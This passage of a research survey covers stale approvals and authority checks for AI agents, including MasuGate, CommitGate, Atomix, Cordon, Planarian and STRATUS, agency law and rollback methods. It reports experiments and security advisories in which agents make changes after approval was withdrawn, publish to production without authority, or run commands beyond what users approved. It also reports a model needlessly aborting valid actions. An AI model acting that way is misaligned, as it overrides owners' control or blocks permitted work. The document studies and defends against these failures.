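The version check caught three because they changed the record, even though nobody had specified that those changes mattered. This is the best argument for accepting its false alarms. When a version check wrongly stops an action, people notice and complain, whereas a condition check with a missing condition may allow harm for months before anyone finds out.

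Developers can look for omissions by deleting one condition at a time and rerunning the harmful cases. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the policy condition, every harmful policy change got through. Deleting the check for work already done let duplicates through on four of the sixteen operations. Deleting the condition that the data is intact had no effect, because the duplicate check caught the same cases. But when both were deleted, some half-finished operations got through, which either condition would have stopped. A developer who tested each condition separately might therefore conclude that the data condition was unnecessary. This method also finds only gaps that the test cases cover, and a developer who forgot a condition may well have forgotten to test for it.

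A company could use its own traffic to find missing conditions by running both checks together. When the version has changed but every stated condition still holds, the software would let the action through and log the change, and someone would review a sample of the log. In ShiftGuard, three of the five missing conditions would have appeared in that log. The other two would not, because a new reference or an exhausted pool doesn't change the agent's record. To find those, someone has to ask which other records could make the action wrong.

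Where a mistake would be permanent, ATR can link an action to everything the agent read. If any of that information changes and no precise test exists for it, ATR replans or blocks the action. Developers then list the harmless changes instead of trying to list every dangerous one, and leaving a harmless change off the list causes an unnecessary delay. This approach still can't cover a fact that the agent never read.

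## How do shared limits and human approvals go stale?

Two agents work for a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Each agent asks to transfer 1 credit. Either transfer alone would bring the total to exactly 10, so the rules allow it. If the requests arrive together, the team can overspend:

1. The policy engine receives agent A's request along with the current total, 9, and allows it.
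2. It receives agent B's request, also with a total of 9, and allows that too.
3. A's transfer goes through and the total rises to 10.
4. B's transfer goes through and the total rises to 11.

Peng gives this as the smallest case of stale authorisation. A conditional write on the accounts wouldn't prevent it, because A takes money from Alice's account and B from Bob's, so neither account changes unexpectedly. The transfers conflict only through the team's total. The same can happen with any limit that several agents share, such as stock in a warehouse, a cloud quota or a cap on refunds to one customer.

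### What counts as a correct outcome

Peng's standard for such systems is *policy-state serializability*. There must be some order in which the finished requests could have happened one at a time, with every decision correct on the facts just before it and the same result at the end. Whichever of the two transfers went first, the engine would allow it at a total of 9 and refuse the other at 10, so allowing both violates the standard.

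Formally, let *S*<sub>*i*</sub> be the policy state (the facts that the rules read) just before request *i* in that order. The rules *P*<sub>*i*</sub> decide from the request and from the values *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> that they read from the state:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*req*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>, *req*<sub>*i*</sub>))

If the decision *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is allow, the action's effect *E*<sub>*i*</sub> produces the next state. If it is deny, nothing changes:

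*S*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>, *req*<sub>*i*</sub>) after an allow, and *S*<sub>*i*</sub> after a deny

A run meets the standard if the requests can be put in some order that satisfies both equations for every request and gives the same effects and final state as the real run. A request that finished before another began must also come first in that order. Otherwise, today's overspending could meet the standard by being placed before yesterday's spending.

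The standard applies to refusals as well, so a system can't meet it by refusing everything. Denying a 1-credit transfer when the total is 9 is as much an error as allowing one when the total is 10. But the standard takes the rules as given, so a run can meet it even if the rules leave out a fact that matters.

### A budget with room for 50 transfers

MasuGate, which Peng proposed in August 2026, enforces this by giving each shared fact a name, such as "the research team's budget". When a request arrives, MasuGate works out which named facts the rules will read and which the action will change. It locks those facts, evaluates the rules, commits the action and then releases the locks. Two transfers by the same team therefore run one after the other, while transfers by different teams can run at the same time.

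Peng tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget with room for 50, and averaged the results over five runs. In a standard setup, where the calling program looked up the total and passed it to the policy engine Cedar, about 81 transfers went through. MasuGate committed exactly 50.

Two simpler methods, a single lock on the whole system and a database transaction with the budget rule written into its code, also committed exactly 50. MasuGate should be judged against these rather than against an unprotected check. With 32 clients, 16 budgets and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate handled 86 transfers a second, compared with 53 for the single lock and about 93 for the hand-written transaction. When the work took no time, the single lock was faster than MasuGate.

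People can change the rules in MasuGate with fewer edits to the trusted code that moves money than the hand-written transaction needs. Five rule changes, such as adding a limit for each agent, took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code in MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version. Peng wrote both versions, so the line counts are only a rough guide.

MasuGate still depends on engineers to name the facts correctly. If they forget that an action uses up a budget, MasuGate doesn't lock the budget. It also can't protect a total that an administrator's script edits directly.

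### Recheck, hold or reserve?

A human approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. Suppose A's transfer needs a manager's consent, and the team has spent 9 credits when the request reaches the manager. B's transfer takes the last credit during the wait. The manager then approves A's transfer, and the approval is stale on arrival. Software can handle the wait in several ways:

- *Rechecking* leaves the budget open and evaluates the rules again after the manager decides. The team can't overspend, but the manager may have approved the transfer for nothing.
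- *Holding* locks the team's budget until the manager decides, so B has to wait.
- *Reserving* sets aside 1 credit for A. No credits remain for B, so the software refuses B's transfer at once. If the manager says no, the credit returns to the budget.

Peng first tried these with one transfer awaiting approval, one competitor for the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers. The unrelated transfers all went through during the wait, except under a lock on the whole system, which stopped everything. With rechecking, the competitor took the budget that the approval depended on. Holding and reserving both preserved the approval. Under the hold, the competitor waited about a second before MasuGate refused it, while under the reservation it was refused immediately.

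In a larger test with 64 clients, 10% of transfers waited one second for approval. The table shows the share of approvals whose basis no longer held, then the share of other teams' transfers that went through during the wait.

| Method | Approvals lost | Other work done, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
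| Hold | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking lost every approval because a competitor used the budget during every wait. Fewer of a real manager's approvals would be lost if fewer agents were competing. Holds and reservations lost no approvals, but they slowed other work once there were 16 or more teams. Peng attributes the slowdown to queues and database overhead in the prototype, so a better implementation might narrow the difference.

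Reservations work for things that software can count, such as money, stock or seats, but not for a status such as a fraud flag. Muro describes a $42,000 supplier payment that passes every check. Three minutes later the supplier goes under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment is due to leave the queue. Reserving $42,000 would keep the budget available, but the payment would still be wrong. Locking the supplier's record would be worse, because it would stop the fraud team from raising the flag. A system that handles such payments needs to reserve the money and recheck the supplier.

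A reservation also takes capacity away from everyone else while the manager is deciding. If a manager goes on holiday with twenty requests unanswered, the team may be unable to spend money that it still has. Reservations therefore need an expiry date, after which the agent has to ask again.

### A simulated purchasing department

Peng's last test combined several limits. Each of 256 purchasing workflows chose an item, checked the agent's daily cost, the team's budget, the stock and whether the order needed approval, then waited and placed the order. The test used no language model. A script made the choices, and a timed delay stood in for reasoning. Half the workflows competed for the same popular teams and items, and a fifth needed approval.

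Peng compared MasuGate with two existing products for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The table shows averages over five runs.

| System | Orders placed | Still valid when placed | Approvals that went stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 2.6 of 14.2 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 19.2 of 20.8 |
| MasuGate, rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 4.4 |
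| MasuGate, reserving | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 13.8 |

Microsoft's toolkit never let an agent exceed its daily cost limit, because its cost counter checks the limit and charges the agent in a single step. The bad orders it allowed involved the team budget and the stock, which it checked before the database changed them. The products therefore failed because Peng's set-up separated the check from the order, rather than because they lacked suitable rules. A company that connected them to its database differently might get better results.

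### A revoked approval can pass a version check

Reserving the budget protects the facts behind an approval, but a manager can also withdraw the approval itself. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares to deploy software, and the owner then revokes the agent's only approval. The revocation changes a record in the approval service but leaves the version numbers of the software, its destination and its settings the same. A check of those version numbers therefore passes, and the deployment goes ahead.

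Checking that some approval exists and that the version is right doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8. Another manager gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws it.

| Approval | Still in force? | Covers the ticket's current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No |
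| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes |

Software that checks the two questions separately gets a yes to each, one from approval 3 and the other from approval 4. Both answers are genuine and up to date, but combining them permits a change to version 8 that no manager's current approval covers.

CommitGate, which Santos-Grueiro first described in July 2026 and has since revised, requires at least one complete, current justification for the exact effect. A justification can have up to five parts:

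- an approval that is still in force and names this effect
- the facts on which the approval depends, such as the ticket's version
- any earlier steps that must have finished
- proof that the request matches what the approval covers, down to the target and contents
- a path that is still open, so that an agent can't act from a branch of work that someone has cancelled

The difference between the sound check and the faulty one is the order of two words in logic, "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀):

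- *Sound*: ∃ justification, ∀ parts, the part is current
- *Faulty*: ∀ parts, ∃ justification, the part is current

CommitGate enforces the first by labelling every part with the justification it belongs to and rejecting mixtures. One complete justification is enough, so if two managers have each approved the current version and one withdraws, the change can still go ahead. Santos-Grueiro found mixed approvals only in cases built for the purpose, not in any of the real security reports in the study.

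### When the approval is in another system

If one service owns both the approval and the ticket, it can check everything in the same step as the write. If they are in separate services, CommitGate uses a single-use permit (Santos-Grueiro calls it a reservation, though it sets aside no part of a limit):

1. CommitGate finds a complete justification.
2. The approval service confirms it and issues a permit for the exact change, with the ticket's version and an expiry time.
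3. The ticket service checks the permit, makes the change and marks the permit as used, all in one step.

If the manager revokes the approval after the second step, the permit still works until it expires. In one test, the approval service issued a permit at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12, and the permit remained usable after a revocation at tick 11. For a permit that lasts *τ* seconds, with both services' clocks within *ε* of the true time, the longest possible delay between issue and use is

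*τ* + 2*ε*

If a permit lasts one second and clocks are accurate to a millisecond, a revoked approval could still take effect up to 1.002 seconds after the permit is issued.

Shorter permits reduce this exposure but may expire before anyone uses them. When sixteen workers shared one client program, a typical permit waited 342 milliseconds, so almost none of the 100-millisecond permits worked. Giving each worker its own program cut the wait to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to separate records then succeeded in time. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record, only one in sixteen succeeded however long the permits lasted, because the first write changed the record's version.

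Compared with a custom-built check that used the same permits, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The added time is therefore due to CommitGate's general-purpose software. Most of the total time is spent moving an approval between two services and saving it.

Santos-Grueiro also used the proof checker Lean to prove that CommitGate's design never accepts a change without a complete justification. The proofs assume that every change goes through the protected service, that the policy lists every relevant fact and that the approval services are honest. They cover a model of the design, not the Python code used in the tests.

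### Seventeen security reports

To find out whether approvals fail this way in deployed products, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for problems that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. In each, the agent did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover. These are five of them:

| Product | What someone approved | What ran | Had anything changed? |
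|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The script after someone had rewritten it | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action after the policy became stricter | Yes |
| OpenClaw | A command in one folder | The command in a different folder | No |
| Cursor | A command shown on screen | The command with arguments the screen had hidden | No |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | No |

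Facts changed after the approval in only 5 of the 17 cases. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. It was still in force, so a last-second check for that would have passed. The remedy for those 12 cases is to show people the whole action and record exactly what they approved.

The 5-to-12 split doesn't show how common each fault is. Santos-Grueiro chose and classified the advisories, and thirteen of them concern OpenClaw. Engineers may also find a mismatch between a command and its approval more easily than a fault that depends on timing.

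### Five models and a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents would notice such changes themselves. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on.

The experiment had three conditions: the agents got no signal of the change, a factual notice of it, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change. Each model had 36 runs per condition, but Anthropic's filter for cyber-security misuse refused many of Fable 5's, so the figures for that model cover only the runs it answered.

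| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14 they could have discovered it by rereading a record, but GPT-5.6 still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma in 13.

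The status tool helped most when the model used it often. GPT-5.6 checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices worked much better than the tool, but they have to arrive in time. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

A warning can also make an agent too cautious. In a separate test, the models received a record that the software had either cleared or marked as invalid, and had to commit or abort without further checks. GPT-5.6 committed only 4 of the 215 invalid actions but also aborted all 54 valid ones, while Qwen committed nearly everything.

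Ordinary benchmarks may miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Every model except Qwen made the change in all three tasks. The official scorer gave these runs full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

### Tests with real agent software

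Two more tests used software that developers already build agents with. In the first, agents running on OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed old bugs in a Python library, then tested and published the fixes. The agents had separate approvals for production and staging, and had instructions to publish to staging if they lost the production approval. The owner silently revoked the production approval after the agents had read it.

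Without an approval check at the moment of publishing, GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests every time, so the result would not have looked wrong. With CommitGate, the agents never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to staging instead. They could therefore continue the task after a refusal, though their instructions had told them where to go next. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish even when the approval stayed in place, so little can be learned about revocation from their runs.

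The second test used LangChain's standard software for pausing an agent until a person approves. The software displays the record when the agent requests approval, receives the approval later, and then carries out the action without rechecking the record. In the 23 runs where an owner changed something before the action, all 28 pending changes went through without authority. CommitGate blocked all 28 in matching runs. A better model would not have helped, because the model doesn't run between the approval and the action.

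One failure occurred without any outside change. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain made both changes, while CommitGate refused the second. That refusal's usefulness is debatable, since a person who approved the two changes together probably wanted both. CommitGate also refused three or four changes per model because someone had edited a field that the agent never read. Any version check can produce this kind of false alarm.

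These tests used CommitGate's policy to decide which changes were unauthorised, so its lack of failures mainly shows that it enforces the policy it receives. Santos-Grueiro mentions a worse result from a competing project, where a reimplementation of CommitGate let through invalid actions 44.5% of the time on a different set of attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that the project used another policy and tested for properties that CommitGate isn't claimed to have.

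### Is an action on outdated facts still authorised?

Suppose an agent has permission to pay a refund, but before it pays, the shop corrects the record to show that the item has no defect. CommitGate and ATR would both stop the payment, but they classify the problem differently. Santos-Grueiro treats current facts as part of authority, so the refund is now unauthorised if the shop's policy requires a defect. Lyu and colleagues treat authority as one of five premises, so the agent still has authority to issue refunds, but this refund is no longer justified.

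*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps one version number for an agent's overall authority and can keep another for the facts behind its authorised actions. When someone withdraws an approval, the second number can advance while the first stays the same. The system then rejects the pending action, but the agent keeps its authority for everything else.

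The broad definition fits how people often give approval. A manager who approves the release of a tested program hasn't approved an untested one, and logging the untested release as "authorised" would mislead an auditor. The UK's rules for dangerous industrial work are similar. As Muro points out, a permit to work doesn't make a job safe by itself, and if conditions change, a supervisor may have to withdraw it and issue a new one.

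The narrower definition makes the next step clearer. If the approval has gone, the agent should ask for another. If the defect has gone, the agent should reconsider the request, because a new approval would only give a manager the chance to approve a bad refund. The two conditions can also need different tests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) treats authority as a lease, which software can check mechanically for expiry and scope. Deciding whether an action still serves the user's goal takes judgement, and the paper warns that combining both in one test hides where the difficulty lies.

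Keeping the parts separate also makes approvals easier to renew. When a user changes part of their instructions midway through a task, the method in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) cancels only the permissions that the change affects, and the agent asks only for the missing approval. If a user changed a hotel booking but not the flight, for example, the agent wouldn't need to ask about the flight again.

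### How the law treats changed circumstances

Courts have long faced the same question about people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains an influential summary of the US rules. It defines agency as a relationship between persons, so it offers a parallel for software agents but does not govern them.

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, "at the time of taking action", that the principal (the person they act for) wants them to take it. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without anyone revoking it, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". An employee with approval to pay a supplier may therefore lose that authority on learning that the supplier is under fraud review. This supports Santos-Grueiro's view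 that facts can be part of authority.

But the legal test depends on what the agent knows or should conclude, while CommitGate's depends on the actual facts. An employee who pays the supplier without any reason to suspect a fraud review probably still has actual authority. Under CommitGate's test, the same payment would be unauthorised. Revocation differs in the same way, since under section 3.10 it takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The difference makes sense because the law determines who bears a loss, and it would be harsh to blame employees for facts they couldn't have known. Software that guards a payment is meant to prevent the loss, so it should use the facts.

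Section 2.02 of the Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, measures the scope of authority by what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act". This leaves a small gap, because the agent may act some time after deciding how.

An agent that has lost its authority can also sometimes still bind its principal to a deal. Under section 3.11, the agent can keep *apparent authority* for as long as an outsider can reasonably believe that it is still authorised. If courts treated software the same way, a company might have to honour an order that its purchasing agent placed after a manager had revoked the approval. The company would then need to tell its suppliers about the revocation as well as record it in its own systems.

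### The case for checking authority at execution

Bucci argues in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that systems should always evaluate authority when an agent acts, not when someone grants it. The document is a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards group, and reports no experiments. Its main argument is that credentials and tasks end at different times. A login token that renews itself overnight can keep an agent working after its task is over. Bucci calls this failure "ghost execution". The token passes every check because none of them covers whether anyone still wants the work done.

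Bucci also proposes that systems consider whether the person behind the agent can still direct it. If the owner of an agent that manages a household's money has a stroke, the agent's permissions stay the same, but nobody can correct or stop it. Software would infer the person's condition from signs such as how responsive they are, and pass control to a designated representative if they stop responding. Bucci leaves open who should have the authority to make that judgement. Under the Restatement's more cautious rule, the agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it.

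Bucci recommends that a system refuse by default when it can't establish current authority, with deliberate exceptions for cases such as emergency access. Bucci also warns that people who receive too many requests start granting broad permission to stop the requests, so systems should check more often where more is at stake instead of asking a person every time. Renewing every approval at every step could therefore leave an organisation with weaker approvals than it had before.

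Checking an approval at execution can't settle every case, because a person may revoke permission just as an agent uses it. Bucci and Lu acknowledge this in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft, and want organisations to decide beforehand whether an action already under way may finish, and how to record it. A service that checks the approval and makes the change in one step at least makes the outcome clear, because it refuses the action if the revocation arrives first. Otherwise, the change has already happened by the time the revocation arrives, and someone has to deal with it.

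## What limits the damage when no check can cover the action?

A check fully protects an action only if the system that carries out the action can test the facts in the same step, and often it can't. A mail server, for example, has no access to the order an email is about, so it can't refuse to send the email if the order has changed, and nobody can recall the email afterward. Many outside services also offer no way to attach a condition to a request.

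One task may also span several systems. Some databases can commit together in two rounds. In the first, each prepares its change and guarantees that it can finish. In the second, a coordinator triggers all the commits. As Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues point out in *Atomix* (2026), ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't provide the first round. Software that has to send a payment and an email must send one first, and if the second keeps failing, the first has already gone out.

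Engineers can still limit the damage. The table lists the main protections, roughly in the order they come into use around an action.

| Protection | What it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stage the effect before release | Software that can hold back every outgoing request | Anything already released |
| Delay a destructive step | A system that can cancel a pending deletion | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
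| Act on a small portion first | Work that divides into parts, and a sign of harm | Harm to the first portion, or harm that appears late |
| Keep a restore point | Saved copies that the action can't reach | Effects in systems the copy doesn't cover |
| Confirm the result | A way to read the outcome from its source | Anything, since it only detects a problem |
| Reverse or compensate | An opposite action that still works | What people saw or did in the meantime |

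### Holding an effect until the task is finished

Atomix is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It treats each effect according to how easily it can be undone:

- *Reversible* effects, such as a hotel booking, happen at once, and Atomix cancels them if the task fails.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as a change to a local file, wait until the end of the task.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as an email, also wait, and the agent gets a notice that they are in a queue.

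Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then sends the customer a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

Staging doesn't suit a step whose result the agent needs immediately, such as a payment whose receipt number goes into the next form. It also lengthens the time between check and use, so the software must recheck the facts at release. Atomix records the version of each thing the agent read, and abandons and retries the task if a version has changed. But its version numbers advance only when a change commits through Atomix, so it won't detect a manager's direct edit to an order.

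Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails would still be sent from tasks that should have been abandoned. They made 500 attempts with each method, 100 for each of five reasons for abandoning the task, including a failed tool, a timeout and an out-of-date reading.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send at once, compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore the workflow and replay it | 200 |
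| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching test where the emails should go out. Two older methods that also hold emails back wrongly sent no emails either, so the benefit comes from holding the email, not from anything unique to Atomix. Atomix's advantage is that connecting a tool took 17 lines of code, compared with 30 and 50 for the older methods. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies each tool.

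Atomix's advantage was smaller in a test of recovery. When 30% of tool calls had a fault, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with restore-and-replay, and at most two with any of the other methods. Restore-and-replay is therefore a reasonable choice for tasks that send nothing irreversible.

### Checking a whole task before anything leaves

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stages a whole task and checks its combined effects. The system applies file changes to a private copy of the workspace and holds messages in an outbox. It then either makes the changes real and releases the messages, or discards both. In one test, an agent's clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but staged more deletions than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded them all.

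Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the main test before they did harm. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, noticed five too late and missed 26. Each of the nine kinds faced five workflows, so the comparison doesn't show how many a company would stop by using several together. The workflows tested security risks, such as a password from a log ending up in a chat message, rather than stale facts. Cordon would stop a refund based on an old limit only if its policy required checking the current limit when the refund was released.

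### Delays and small batches

A delay, such as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion, gives people time to cancel a mistaken action. It works best if software repeats the original check when the wait ends. Otherwise, the delay helps only if someone notices the mistake. Some deletions can't wait, such as deleting a file that contains a leaked password.

If an action consists of many similar parts, the agent can do a few first. Suppose it has 10,000 refunds to pay and 2% are wrong. A first batch of 100 will contain at least one wrong refund with probability

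1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

If only 0.1% are wrong, the probability falls to about 10%. Small batches therefore tend to reveal a false premise that affects much of the work, such as an outdated refund limit, but tend to miss rare errors. Someone also has to recognise the wrong refund, and the facts may change after the first batch passes.

### What a restore point has to include

A restore point is a saved state that the agent or its user can return to. Chen, Dong and colleagues compared Cordon's restore points with those in Git, which programmers use to track versions of files. In 15 trials, they ran scripted tasks that went wrong, then undid the damage and checked whether work could continue.

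It could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon but in none with Git's ordinary restore command, which left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git wasn't tracking the new files. Resetting Git and deleting the untracked files worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds, but the whole cycle of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git, because Cordon does more of the work in advance.

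Restoring local files can create a new inconsistency if the agent has also changed an outside service. For example, a restored report might no longer match the database it describes. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with restore points that cover files, running programs and remote changes. To create one, the system pauses and saves the agent's workspace and records the current position in a list of the agent's requests to outside services. To roll back, it reverses the requests made after that point, newest first, and restores the workspace.

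For each database change, Planarian saves the affected rows beforehand and records which rows the change touched, all in the same transaction as the change. It can then restore deleted or altered rows and remove new ones. It rejects any request that it can't make reversible. The remote part of the prototype works only with SQL databases, so it wouldn't help with an email or a payment.

Planarian added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system administration, software configuration and database tasks. Rollback also helped agents find better plans. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, but only 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain came from snapshots altering the games' timing, since taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised scores.

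The copies must also be out of the action's reach. Grigorev's automated snapshots disappeared in the same command as the production database.

### Confirming the result, then undoing it

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combine a restore point with a test of the result. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems without human help. Each attempted repair has four steps:

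1. STRATUS records the current state.
2. An agent carries out up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures how serious the fault now is.
4. If the fault is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, another agent undoes them.

The severity score is

*μ* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*V* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*L*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* reflect how much each matters. In one illustration, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so it stays. An attempt with a faulty program raises it from 15 to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to 15.

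With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting each attempt in a clean state, although 13 problems is a small sample and newer models may get more repairs right the first time. In a second test, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but often by restarting a program, which removed the artificial fault. A restart wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

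The check can find only harm that affects the score. The canary left on a bad image in the Kubernetes experiment would pass because it raised no alarm. For a refund, a better check is to look for exactly one completed payment in the payment system. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (*Tracking State Footprints*, 2026) argue that outside systems should report when an effect has become lasting and visible, not just when they have accepted a request.

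### Sagas

If an effect has already gone out, the remaining option is a second action that makes up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this idea for databases, where a long transaction can hold up many short ones. They proposed splitting it into a chain of short transactions, called a saga, with other work running in between. Each step has a compensating step. If the third of three steps fails, the sequence is

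book hotel → book car → *flight fails* → cancel car → cancel hotel

The database guarantees that either the whole chain completes or the compensating steps amend the part that did.

A compensating step may not restore things to how they would have been if the agent had never acted, because others can see each step as soon as it commits. If the agent held the last hotel room for twenty minutes, another guest may have gone elsewhere, and the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. The compensating step can also fail. After a duplicate refund, a shop can ask the customer to return 80 GBP, but the customer may refuse.

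Mraz and colleagues propose features that would make an agent's changes to outside services easier to reverse. A service would keep changes tentative until the agent confirms them, and could undo every change labeled with a given task. It would also declare which operations are reversible and how, let the agent make a change conditional on the facts it read still being true, and offer private working copies that take few resources to create. This is a research agenda, and they haven't built these features.

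### Deleting a file that a new job needs

Suppose an agent is clearing out old storage and finds a large data file that seems unused. The list of jobs that might use the file is in a separate scheduling system, so the storage service can't check it while deleting the file.

1. At 10:00:00, the agent asks the scheduler and learns that no job uses the file.
2. At 10:00:02, a new job starts and begins reading it.
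3. At 10:00:03, the agent deletes it.

The agent had permission, and its check was correct. The outcome depends on how the storage service deletes files and what copies exist.

| Method | What people can get back | What stays broken |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | Nothing, unless they can rebuild the file | The job, and any later job that needs the file |
| Seven-day recoverable deletion | The exact file, if they ask within seven days | The job, until someone restores the file and reruns it |
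| Restoration from last night's snapshot | The file as it was last night | The job, and any changes to the file since the snapshot |

The job fails in all three cases if it needs to read the file again, because even a recoverable deletion removes the file from its usual place. STRATUS similarly replaces deletions with moves to a backup volume. To protect the job as well, the service could leave the file in place for seven days and check the scheduler again before deleting it. The second check would find this job if it was still running, though another job could start just after the check.

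Seven days is also too short if only a monthly job uses the file and that job fails after the deadline. A snapshot might still help if it was taken after the file was created and hasn't expired.

A job that stops with an error when a file is missing is fairly easy to repair. If the job instead treats the missing file as empty and publishes a report, restoring the file won't withdraw the report or reverse decisions people based on it.

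### Does undo encourage careless action?

An agent that can undo its mistakes may check less carefully, and so may the person who approves its work. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems in its first test, and five or more times in over 30%.

Chen, Pan and colleagues intend this, and they prove that severity never rises above its starting level. But the proof assumes that undo is exact, and it counts only the states that other agents see between attempts. While a failed repair raises severity from 15 to 30, customers have to use the worse service. Nine failed repairs could therefore cause nine disruptions, even if STRATUS undoes each repair perfectly.

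The published results don't settle the objection, because they measure completed tasks and contained damage, not whether agents take more risks when they know they can undo their actions. The objection is still a good reason to limit the number of attempts, as STRATUS does, and to keep strict checks on actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent can reasonably experiment with a private copy of some files, but it shouldn't send emails as freely, because it can't reliably take them back.

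### When a rollback overwrites newer work

A rollback is itself an action based on old information. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a customer's refund limit from 100 to 150 GBP. A manager then notices signs of fraud and cuts it to 50. If the software later undoes the agent's change by restoring the saved value, the limit goes back to 100, overwriting the manager's decision. The AWS outage began with the same kind of fault, when a slow program wrote an old plan over a newer one.

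Planarian avoids the problem by assuming that nobody else changes the same remote data, and STRATUS avoids it by letting only one agent make changes at a time. Neither approach is safe in a company where staff and other software edit the same records.

One remedy is to make the undo a conditional write. The software restores the limit to 100 only if it is still the 150 that the agent wrote. Otherwise, it leaves the limit unchanged and asks a person. A version check would be stricter, because it would also detect when someone had changed the limit and then deliberately set it back to 150.

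For quantities, it is often better to reverse the change than to restore the old value. Suppose a shop has 20 kettles and an agent mistakenly records a delivery of five, making 25. The shop then sells three, leaving 22 on record. Restoring the old value gives 20, but subtracting the false delivery gives

22 − 5 = 17

which is the true number.

Undoing one agent's work must also leave other agents' unrelated work alone. Mraz and colleagues propose recording what each task read and wrote, so that software can undo a failed task's changes and deal with any tasks that relied on them, while unrelated work continues. If another agent has already ordered kettles based on the false stock figure, that order has to be dealt with as well as the figure.

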